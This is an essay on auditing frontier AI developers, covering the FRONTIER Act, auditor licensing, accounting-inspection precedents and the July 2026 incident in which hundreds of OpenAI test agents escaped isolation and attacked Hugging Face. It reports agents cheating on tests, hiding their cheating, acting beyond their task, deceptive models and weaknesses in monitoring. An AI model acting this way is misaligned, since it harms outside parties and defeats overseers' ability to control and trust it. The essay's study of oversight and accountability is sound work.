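By mid-November the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for outside audits but hasn't endorsed all of it, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports.

The main dispute is about state law. The July version would stop states from imposing their own audit duties on frontier developers, and Rep. Lori Trahan's office named the Illinois law as one of that version's targets. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a rewrite that would leave stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The new version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which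 AI systems help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January expires with the session. Democrats will then control both chambers, but the president is a Republican. On a panel in early December, a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate both doubted that a comprehensive AI law would pass within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

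Even if Congress passed the bill soon, audits would take time to begin. Suppose the bill became law on 1 July 2027 and the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO a year later. Large developers would have to hire a compliance auditor by July 2028. The largest would have until July 2029 to hire an IVO, whose first report might not arrive until the start of 2030. If the July version of the bill displaced the Illinois law on the day it passed, Illinois's first audits might never happen. In a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces, AVERI, the institute that designs AI audits, therefore asked Congress to leave state laws alone until the federal replacements are ready.

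### Does anyone require a second monitor?

None of these arrangements requires two auditors to answer the same question about the same developer. The EU code comes closest, since an "adequate number" of evaluators presumably means more than one, but it lets the company decide how many. The Accord calls for "an" external auditor.

The FRONTIER Act would subject the largest developers to two checks, each by a single reviewer. If an IVO overlooked a fault in Larkfield's tests, the compliance auditor probably wouldn't catch it, because she would be checking whether Larkfield ran the tests it promised. The Act also doesn't clearly stop one firm from doing both jobs.

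The bill allows the Under Secretary to order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an earlier finding. This could work like the back-checks in Gujarat if a different IVO did the second assessment. But the bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to order any. A requirement to repeat, say, one in five assessments, chosen at random, would be more convincing, because no IVO would know which of its reports someone else was going to check.

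The bill also lets IVOs subcontract specialised work, such as tests for biological risk. This makes sense when only a few teams have the skills. But three licensed IVOs might all hire the same biologists, and a regulator comparing their reports would be reading one team's opinion three times. Licences could at least require each IVO to disclose which subcontractor did which test.

### Who would check the IVOs?

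The FRONTIER Act relies mostly on licensing. To license an IVO, the Under Secretary would have to approve its methods, its plan for keeping them current and its staff's qualifications, and find that it is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the IVO lost its independence, departed seriously from its plan, or used obsolete methods. Expert panels could advise on both granting and revoking licences.

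The bill leaves the meaning of independence largely to her regulations. It would bar a compliance auditor from having a financial interest in the company it audits, but it contains no such rule for IVOs. It also doesn't settle whether an IVO could sell consulting to the company it assesses. American law has restricted this for financial auditors since 2002, because an auditor who also sells advice to a client could lose both fees by displeasing that client.

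Nobody would have to inspect an IVO's work regularly. The Under Secretary could ask for the evidence behind any report, and IVOs would have to keep that evidence for five years. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they seem. It wouldn't have to check whether any particular assessment was right.

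Lawsuits would add little pressure. IVOs would be immune from claims for losses when a catastrophic risk materialises, except for deaths and serious injuries that they caused by willful misconduct. The plaintiff would have to prove this with clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that met its obligations and followed the Under Secretary's rules would be legally deemed not to have committed willful misconduct.

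There is a reasonable case for immunity, because an IVO with 50 employees couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe, and few would apply for a licence without protection. But the law also shielded the rating agencies, and the bill is safer than that arrangement only if it provides the supervision they lacked.

The immunity also covers mistaken approvals but probably not false alarms. An IVO that wrongly approved Larkfield 3 would be protected if the model then caused a catastrophe. But if an IVO wrongly raised an alarm and a three-month suspension lost Larkfield $2 billion in sales, Larkfield's claim wouldn't arise from a catastrophe, so the immunity probably wouldn't apply. Other legal protections for people who report to the government might, but a cautious IVO would rather not rely on them. Congress could fix this by protecting referrals made in good faith.

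The bill sets fines for developers but none for independent verification organisations (IVOs). The Under Secretary would punish careless work by an IVO mainly by revoking its licence, which is hard to do when there are few IVOs. Smaller penalties, such as a fine or a ban on new clients, would be easier to impose and would therefore deter careless work more effectively.

Auditors also need a standard to audit against. The bill requires compliance auditors to follow "generally accepted" auditing approaches, but few exist for AI. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the December panel that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure. Keith reports that Schruers suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. An early version of California's SB 813 would have created a state commission on AI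 standards and safety, according to a California Assembly analysis. Under the signed law, working groups help identify standards, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

### What happened when someone inspected the accountants?

American accountants had a similar argument. Until 2002, their large firms reviewed one another. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a favourable review shortly after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose false accounts Andersen had approved. Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers the firms that audit listed companies, writes auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and punishes bad auditors. Companies still pay their own auditors, but a committee of independent directors must hire them. Under the White House Accord, a board committee oversees the auditors' reports but is not given the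 power to hire the auditors.

The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years if it audits fewer. Inspectors choose some of the firm's audits, read the working papers and ask whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion. They publish what they find wrong with particular audits. Criticisms of the firm's general quality controls stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. This gives firms a strong reason to fix them, but investors may never learn that a firm had a problem.

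Inspections seem to have improved auditing. More than 600 small audit firms left the market after the 2002 reforms, and *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that they tended to be of lower quality than the firms that stayed. The reforms also made other changes, so this evidence doesn't isolate the effect of inspections.

Lamoreaux (2016) made a better comparison in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* Some foreign governments had barred the board from inspecting local firms that audited companies listed in the United States. Auditors the board could inspect were more likely than those it couldn't to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulation. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways from those that don't,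 but Lamoreaux didn't find the same gap before inspections began.

*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to surprising earnings after the inspection regime began, which suggests that investors trusted the reported earnings more.

China kept American inspectors out for years but admitted them in 2022, when its companies faced removal from American stock exchanges. The inspectors reviewed eight audits by two firms in mainland China and Hong Kong and found serious deficiencies in seven. The sample was tiny, and inspectors tend to pick risky audits. Still, both firms belonged to famous international networks, and concern for their reputations evidently hadn't prevented the deficiencies.

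Two decades of inspections haven't made auditing reliable, even though auditors know their work will be checked. In 2024 the PCAOB found that 39% of the audits it reviewed lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest firms the rate was 20%. These figures overstate the problem across all audits because of how inspectors choose their cases, and an audit with too little evidence can still reach the right conclusion.

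The PCAOB has also had trouble with its own independence. In 2019, KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly for misconduct involving people it had hired from the board. This risk would be greater for an AI inspectorate, because it would recruit from the same small group of people as the IVOs and the developers.

The board is politically weaker than its record would suggest. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which already supervised it. The provision failed in the Senate on procedural grounds. The SEC's chairman then asked the head of the board to resign, and the SEC approved a budget for 2026 about 9% smaller than the year before. An inspectorate for AI would probably be just as vulnerable, especially if it annoyed companies that a president wanted to help.

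If five AI developers each received two IVO reports a year, inspectors could read all ten, whereas the PCAOB can sample only a fraction of the audits it oversees. Each report would be harder to inspect, though, because nobody has detailed standards for what counts as enough evidence that a model won't sabotage its developer, as accountants do for the claim that a company owns its inventory. At first, inspectors could check simpler things, such as whether the IVO did the tests it described, saw the records it cited and disclosed the limits on its access.

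### Which tests should governments do themselves?

Some tests are too sensitive to give to a private firm. To judge whether Larkfield 3 gives useful advice about nuclear weapons, an examiner has to know which answers are correct, and US law keeps much of that knowledge secret. A private team without security clearance might mistake a dangerous answer for nonsense and pass it. Sharing the correct answers with several IVOs would create the risk that the test was meant to reduce. A government laboratory already has this information and the security to protect it.

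A public tester also has no client to lose, and it may search harder for flaws. The UK AI Security Institute got past safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol after four private teams had finished testing them.

The usual objection is that governments lack the staff. At the December panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center questioned whether existing federal agencies have the expertise and coordination, Keith reports. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, said his colleagues want a way to require audits without expanding government.

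But even with private auditing, the government would need experts for more than licensing IVOs. If an IVO reported an imminent danger under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would need a written factual basis for a final order against the model. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order there, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Larkfield would send its best engineers to that hearing. If the department had never tested a frontier model itself, it would be relying entirely on the IVO.

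A more awkward objection is that the government has interests of its own. An army that wants to use Larkfield 3 may not welcome a public laboratory's finding that the model is dangerous. The FRONTIER Act excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so the IVOs wouldn't have to assess the risks of that activity. The same department would license the IVOs, receive their reports and decide whether to act on them. An official who wanted a model released could apply pressure at all three stages.

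A sensible division of work would have public laboratories do the few tests that depend on secret knowledge or could help an attacker, while private auditors examine the company's records, management and other claims. A separate inspectorate would check the private auditors. Someone would also need to check the public laboratories, perhaps experts with security clearances who answer to the legislature and can report that officials have ignored a result.

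The PCAOB's funding model is one possible answer to the shortage of staff. The PCAOB gets most of its money from fees on listed companies and can pay more than ordinary government salaries. The FRONTIER Act would also charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of their registration. Congress would have to fund the licensing and supervision of IVOs each year. If five of the largest developers each paid $20 million a year, the resulting $100 million would cover 200 specialists at $500,000 each. Those specialists might still earn less than they would at Larkfield, but the gap would be much smaller.

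## What happens after an auditor finds a problem?

Suppose an auditor discovers that nobody at Larkfield reads the alerts from its monitoring software. She reports this and Larkfield thanks her, but the alerts still go unread, so nobody is safer even though she has done her job. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the political scientist Mark Bovens, divides accountability into three steps that help show what is missing. A company has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a legislature or a board. The forum can question the company and pass judgement. The company may then face consequences.

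An auditor can help outsiders get explanations from a developer and question it, but she usually can't impose consequences, so her findings have to reach someone who can. Frontier developers now explain themselves much more than they did in 2023. Outsiders can question them, though mostly on terms the developers set. Consequences have been rare, and the most severe so far seem to be those a developer imposed on itself.

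### Six days inside OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best case for judging all three steps. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped an environment meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face's systems. No auditor caught the attack. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly a day later.

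OpenAI then invited three outsiders to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They describe their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, from 29 to 31 July, but OpenAI asked them back twice in August, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data, and they spent six days there in all. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing.

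The agreement limited the auditors to seven questions about the agents' behaviour up to 13 July. They could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI had added one of the seven questions, whether the test itself had contributed. This was a fair question, but also the one most likely to spread the blame beyond OpenAI. The test had contributed. Its makers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be attacked in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

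Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks the investigation may have missed the most important part of the incident, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The agents compromised OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, and he considers this more relevant to how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

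The investigators also had far too much to read, because many of the records were millions of words or word fragments long. They gave most of the reading to AI assistants running GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, which made it an awkward choice. The rest ran on an internal model that OpenAI had closed off even to its own researchers. One assistant left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. Wijk said the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the attackers' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had lied to them, though they noticed no case of it.

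The team could not have read everything by hand in six days. A model from another developer could have checked the analysis, but OpenAI might not have wanted to send its secrets to a competitor. More time would also have helped. According to The Indian Express, Cotra said that the team's view of the incident changed a lot over the six days, and that they understood how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. Their report would have been much less reliable if OpenAI had held them to the original two days.

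### What the outsiders added

The investigators published 91 pages on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own shorter report. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other and about 700 had joined the attack. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had previously believed one or two agents were responsible. The records also showed that agents joined despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned task. Some had tried to hide their cheating, though seldom from people.

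The outside report also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, and that they already had a way to produce the answers to the test. News reports had wrongly described the break-in as an attempt to steal those answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions both motives but calls looking up solutions a primary driver. This matters because a company that thinks its agents were after the answers may protect the answers and leave the scoring exposed.

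OpenAI's account covered things the outsiders were not allowed to investigate. OpenAI admitted that one of its teams had seen warning signs in late May, and that the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July had not grasped the significance of those signs. However, nobody outside OpenAI has publicly checked its account of its own response, which is the part it has most reason to present favorably. Forlini notes that OpenAI's technical report also left out the exact instructions staff gave the agents. The outside report described those instructions only in general terms.

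OpenAI did fairly well on Bovens's first step. The public got a long explanation within six weeks, and independent people had tested part of it.

### Questions in Washington and a lawsuit in California

Congress had less success with the second step. On 9 September Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a Senate subcommittee, opened an investigation with a letter to OpenAI in which he cited the outside report and asked 16 questions. He complained that the company had "redacted many important details", according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. House members had already requested internal records of the incident, with a deadline of 24 August, but received only some, a week late. One of them, Greg Casar, objected that giving "hand-picked investigators" six days of supervised access was not the same as releasing the facts to the public, as Mother Jones' *Don't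 be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports.

Hawley held a hearing on 30 September. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. METR's president, Chris Painter, and the head of Apollo Research did testify, so the senators could question the monitors but not the company. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, according to Krishnan (2026) in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. A subpoena would oblige a company to answer, unlike a letter or an invitation, but most senators don't seem eager to use one.

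California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state says that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and that the testing is a public nuisance. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

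Bonta's complaint says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. METR's team had agreed not to examine whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern. As attorney general, Bonta didn't have to accept that limit, but his office says OpenAI still hasn't answered some of its detailed questions.

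The state also wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000, about the value of the free computing that the outside investigators used. A court could count violations in other ways, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter much more than the penalties. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

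OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Its spokesman also cited the detailed and independent reports on the incident as evidence of its openness, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). These included the outside report that Hawley had used to attack the company.

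Meanwhile OpenAI made substantial changes on its own. It paused some training of its latest models and, as of late August, was still holding back its largest planned run. It now requires automatic monitoring of models' reasoning in more of its training and tests. After the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says these measures have been expensive and have delayed its research.

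These changes are hard to attribute to the auditors, because assessing the repairs was outside their scope and OpenAI had strong reasons to act anyway. Outsiders did later test some of OpenAI's defences in a three-week exercise, and METR published the results in October. One METR staff member and one from Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

Two experts quoted by Common Dreams say no government agency has both the authority and the expertise to investigate such an incident. They want a federal body that can demand documents and testimony and bring in groups like METR. Air crash investigators already work this way, and airlines can't restrict their questions.

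### What did Anthropic change after METR's reviews?

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. The process resembles academic peer review. Anthropic writes down why it thinks a risk is low, METR looks for flaws in the argument, and Anthropic can revise the report before METR publishes its final opinion.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed little risk of catastrophic sabotage. METR mainly objected that Anthropic was too confident that a model with bad intentions would reveal them in its written reasoning or in tests. An early draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised its report, the final review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones.

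One of METR's questions led Anthropic to correct an error that its own staff had apparently missed. If a developer rewards or punishes a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good rather than reasoning that is accurate. Anthropic first told METR that it had done a negligible amount of such training. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. It later published information about how it had handled the problem in several models.

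The review of the February 2026 report was harsher. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the lowest probability that employees could choose was "less than 50%". An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero, so the survey was of little use for showing that the risk was very low.

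Five of the 16 participants initially gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It expected Anthropic to correct this, and dropped that criticism from the updated version of its review. Four other significant issues remained, including the objection that AI could dangerously speed up research without replacing researchers entirely.

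METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because its own tests suggested so and the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. The review came far too late to affect the release, so if the model had been dangerous, people would have found out through an accident.

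By August Anthropic's risk report did discuss how much AI was speeding up its research, so METR's objection may have had some effect. METR's November review found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for acceleration. This disagreement matters more than a badly worded survey, but Anthropic can still reject METR's reading. The reviews have made Anthropic's explanations more accurate, and the company answered dozens of questions it could have refused. But there is little sign that the reviews have changed what it does with its models.

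### Three dismissals at OpenAI

METR couldn't rely on Anthropic's written answers alone in 2025, so it asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published. Such checks depend on staff feeling safe enough to contradict their employer.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says he was told the problem was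 how they had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job.

Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something important. Whether the dismissal was fair depends on what the person shared, how they shared it and what the rules said, and outsiders don't know enough about any of these to judge.

The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. Suppose an engineer at Larkfield knows that a safety test was badly run, and an auditor asks her about it. She has seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute involving an auditor, and she can't tell exactly what they did wrong. Her safest course is to say as little as possible. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. Apollo Research's duty to tell OpenAI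 about unapproved contacts, announced a month later, is unlikely to reassure employees.

A developer could reduce the problem by telling staff in writing, before an assessment starts, what they may discuss with the assessors. Someone outside the company's management should also decide whether a disclosure to an auditor justified punishment. Financial auditing offers a partial precedent. American law has forbidden executives of listed companies to coerce or mislead their auditors since 2002. For now, an OpenAI employee who doesn't trust the official channels can go to the state. When Bonta announced his lawsuit, his office asked anyone with relevant information to contact it.

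### Has an outside finding ever stopped a release?

In the clearest recent case of a developer holding back a model, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after running its own tests. It had planned to release the model in October 2026. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and it cheated less than any other model on Gray Swan's tracker. This is modest outside evidence that the delay was worthwhile, though cheating on tests is only one of the problems OpenAI might have been trying to fix.

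There seems to be no public case of a developer cancelling or postponing a major release mainly because a private auditor objected. Outsiders have often got faults fixed before a launch, as the British and American government institutes did. Some of those fixes may have caused unannounced delays of a few days, and an evaluator's private warning could have contributed to a decision that the company described as its own. But if private auditors had much influence over releases, there would probably be more public evidence of it.

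In June, the US Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 after its release because of a technique that officials considered dangerous and Anthropic did not. METR and Anthropic had a similar disagreement over the acceleration threshold, which led to a critical report. Unlike METR, the officials had the power to suspend a model, whether or not they had the better argument.

### When publicity was enough

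Auditors without legal power have sometimes changed companies' behaviour by publicly naming them. In 2018 the Gender Shades study reported how often three companies' systems misjudged whether a photograph showed a man or a woman, and all three did worst on darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested those companies' systems for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and also tested systems from two companies that the first study had not named.

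| Company | Named in the first study? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions that performed much better. Amazon and Kairos did worse than any of them, even though they could have read the first study. This suggests that companies respond much more to criticism of their own products than to news of a problem in their industry.

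The comparison isn't conclusive. Amazon and Kairos weren't in the first test, so they might have been improving from an even worse start. The second test also used the same photographs, and a company could improve more on those than on others. Still, error rates fell so far at Microsoft and Face++ that publicity probably caused some of the drop.

Frontier developers may be harder to shame into action. The three companies could satisfy both critics and customers by making their software more accurate, but a frontier developer that holds back a powerful model satisfies its critics and loses sales. Raji and Buolamwini could also buy access and repeat the test, which outsiders can't do with a model that a developer keeps for internal use. Publicity should therefore work best for faults in public products that are cheap to fix and easy to measure. The 2019 study is also a reason to name companies,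 which METR's Frontier Risk Report largely avoided when comparing them.

### Who can force a change?

If a developer ignores both the auditor and the newspapers, someone else has to act.

| Who | What they could do with an auditor's finding | What they have done so far |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's board | Stop a release or replace the managers | No well-known case of a board doing so because of an outside finding |
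| Customers | Leave, or demand repairs in a contract | Little public evidence either way |
| Insurers | Raise premiums or refuse cover | Some want to limit their cover for AI mistakes |
| Courts | Demand documents, order changes, award damages | At least two lawsuits over the Hugging Face break-in are in progress |
| Regulators | Suspend a model or fine its developer, where the law allows | The Commerce Department suspended Fable 5 |

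A board can act fastest because it needs nobody's permission and can see everything, but its members may share the managers' wish to launch. California has some influence over OpenAI's internal checks. When Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. If the committee ignored a serious finding, the state might be able to argue that OpenAI had broken the agreement.

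Customers could do more than they have to get faults repaired. Suppose a bank pays Larkfield $50 million a year. The bank's contract could let it leave without penalty if Larkfield failed to repair a serious fault within 60 days of an auditor's report. The finding would then threaten Larkfield's income without any new law. This would work for faults that affect the bank, such as leaked data, but the bank has less reason to insist on a repair when the fault mainly endangers other people.

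Courts are slow, and they have to fit AI agents into laws that legislators wrote for people. Besides California's case, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in September under the state's computer-access law. The group wants a court order to stop the company's agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit. Liu reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that criminal laws often require proof that someone intended the harm, which is difficult when an agent acts on its own. Ohm suggested that developers should be strictly liable, meaning liable even without intent or carelessness, when their agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Such a rule would also give insurers a reason to read audit reports.

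### Do audits make developers look safer than they are?

Critics say voluntary auditing gives companies unearned credibility. A company chooses friendly terms, the auditor does honest work within them, and the public hears only that independent experts looked into it. OpenAI's use of the outside report in answering California's lawsuit fits this description quite well. According to The Indian Express, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argues that AI companies could give assessors access to their systems, as the owners of nuclear and aircraft systems do despite having trade secrets.

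A more uncomfortable example is METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June 2026. METR took OpenAI's detection of the model's cheating as a sign that the company would also notice something worse. Just over two weeks later, OpenAI's agents were attacking another company, and OpenAI didn't realise it for about a week. Most of those agents ran on an internal model that METR's evaluation hadn't covered, and METR had told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Even so, the delay showed that readers could not rely on METR's reassurance about detection.

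Defenders reply that a limited audit is better than none. Without the outside investigators, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of the break-in, with less detail about what the agents were trying to do. Critics would also have had less evidence, since Hawley based his letter partly on the investigators' findings. If evaluators refused every imperfect offer, companies could turn to less careful evaluators or stop inviting any.

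Both sides can be right about the same audit. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Larkfield's monitoring is sound. The auditor always passes sound monitoring, but because her access is limited, she also passes 40% of unsound monitoring. After a favourable report, the reader should be 71% confident that the monitoring is sound. If he wrongly believes that she passes only 10% of unsound monitoring, he will be 91% confident. He has learned something from the audit, but he also trusts Larkfield's monitoring 20 percentage points more than he should.

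The remedy is to correct readers' estimate of the auditor, and METR tries to help by describing the limits of its reports at length, including the risk that its AI assistants had misled it about the break-in. But few people read page 27 of a 91-page report, and a company that cites the report has no reason to mention that page. A law or an industry standard could require any developer that cites an audit to state, in the same place, what the auditor wasn't allowed to examine. OpenAI would then have had to mention in its reply to California that the independent investigators did not assess its safeguards or repairs.
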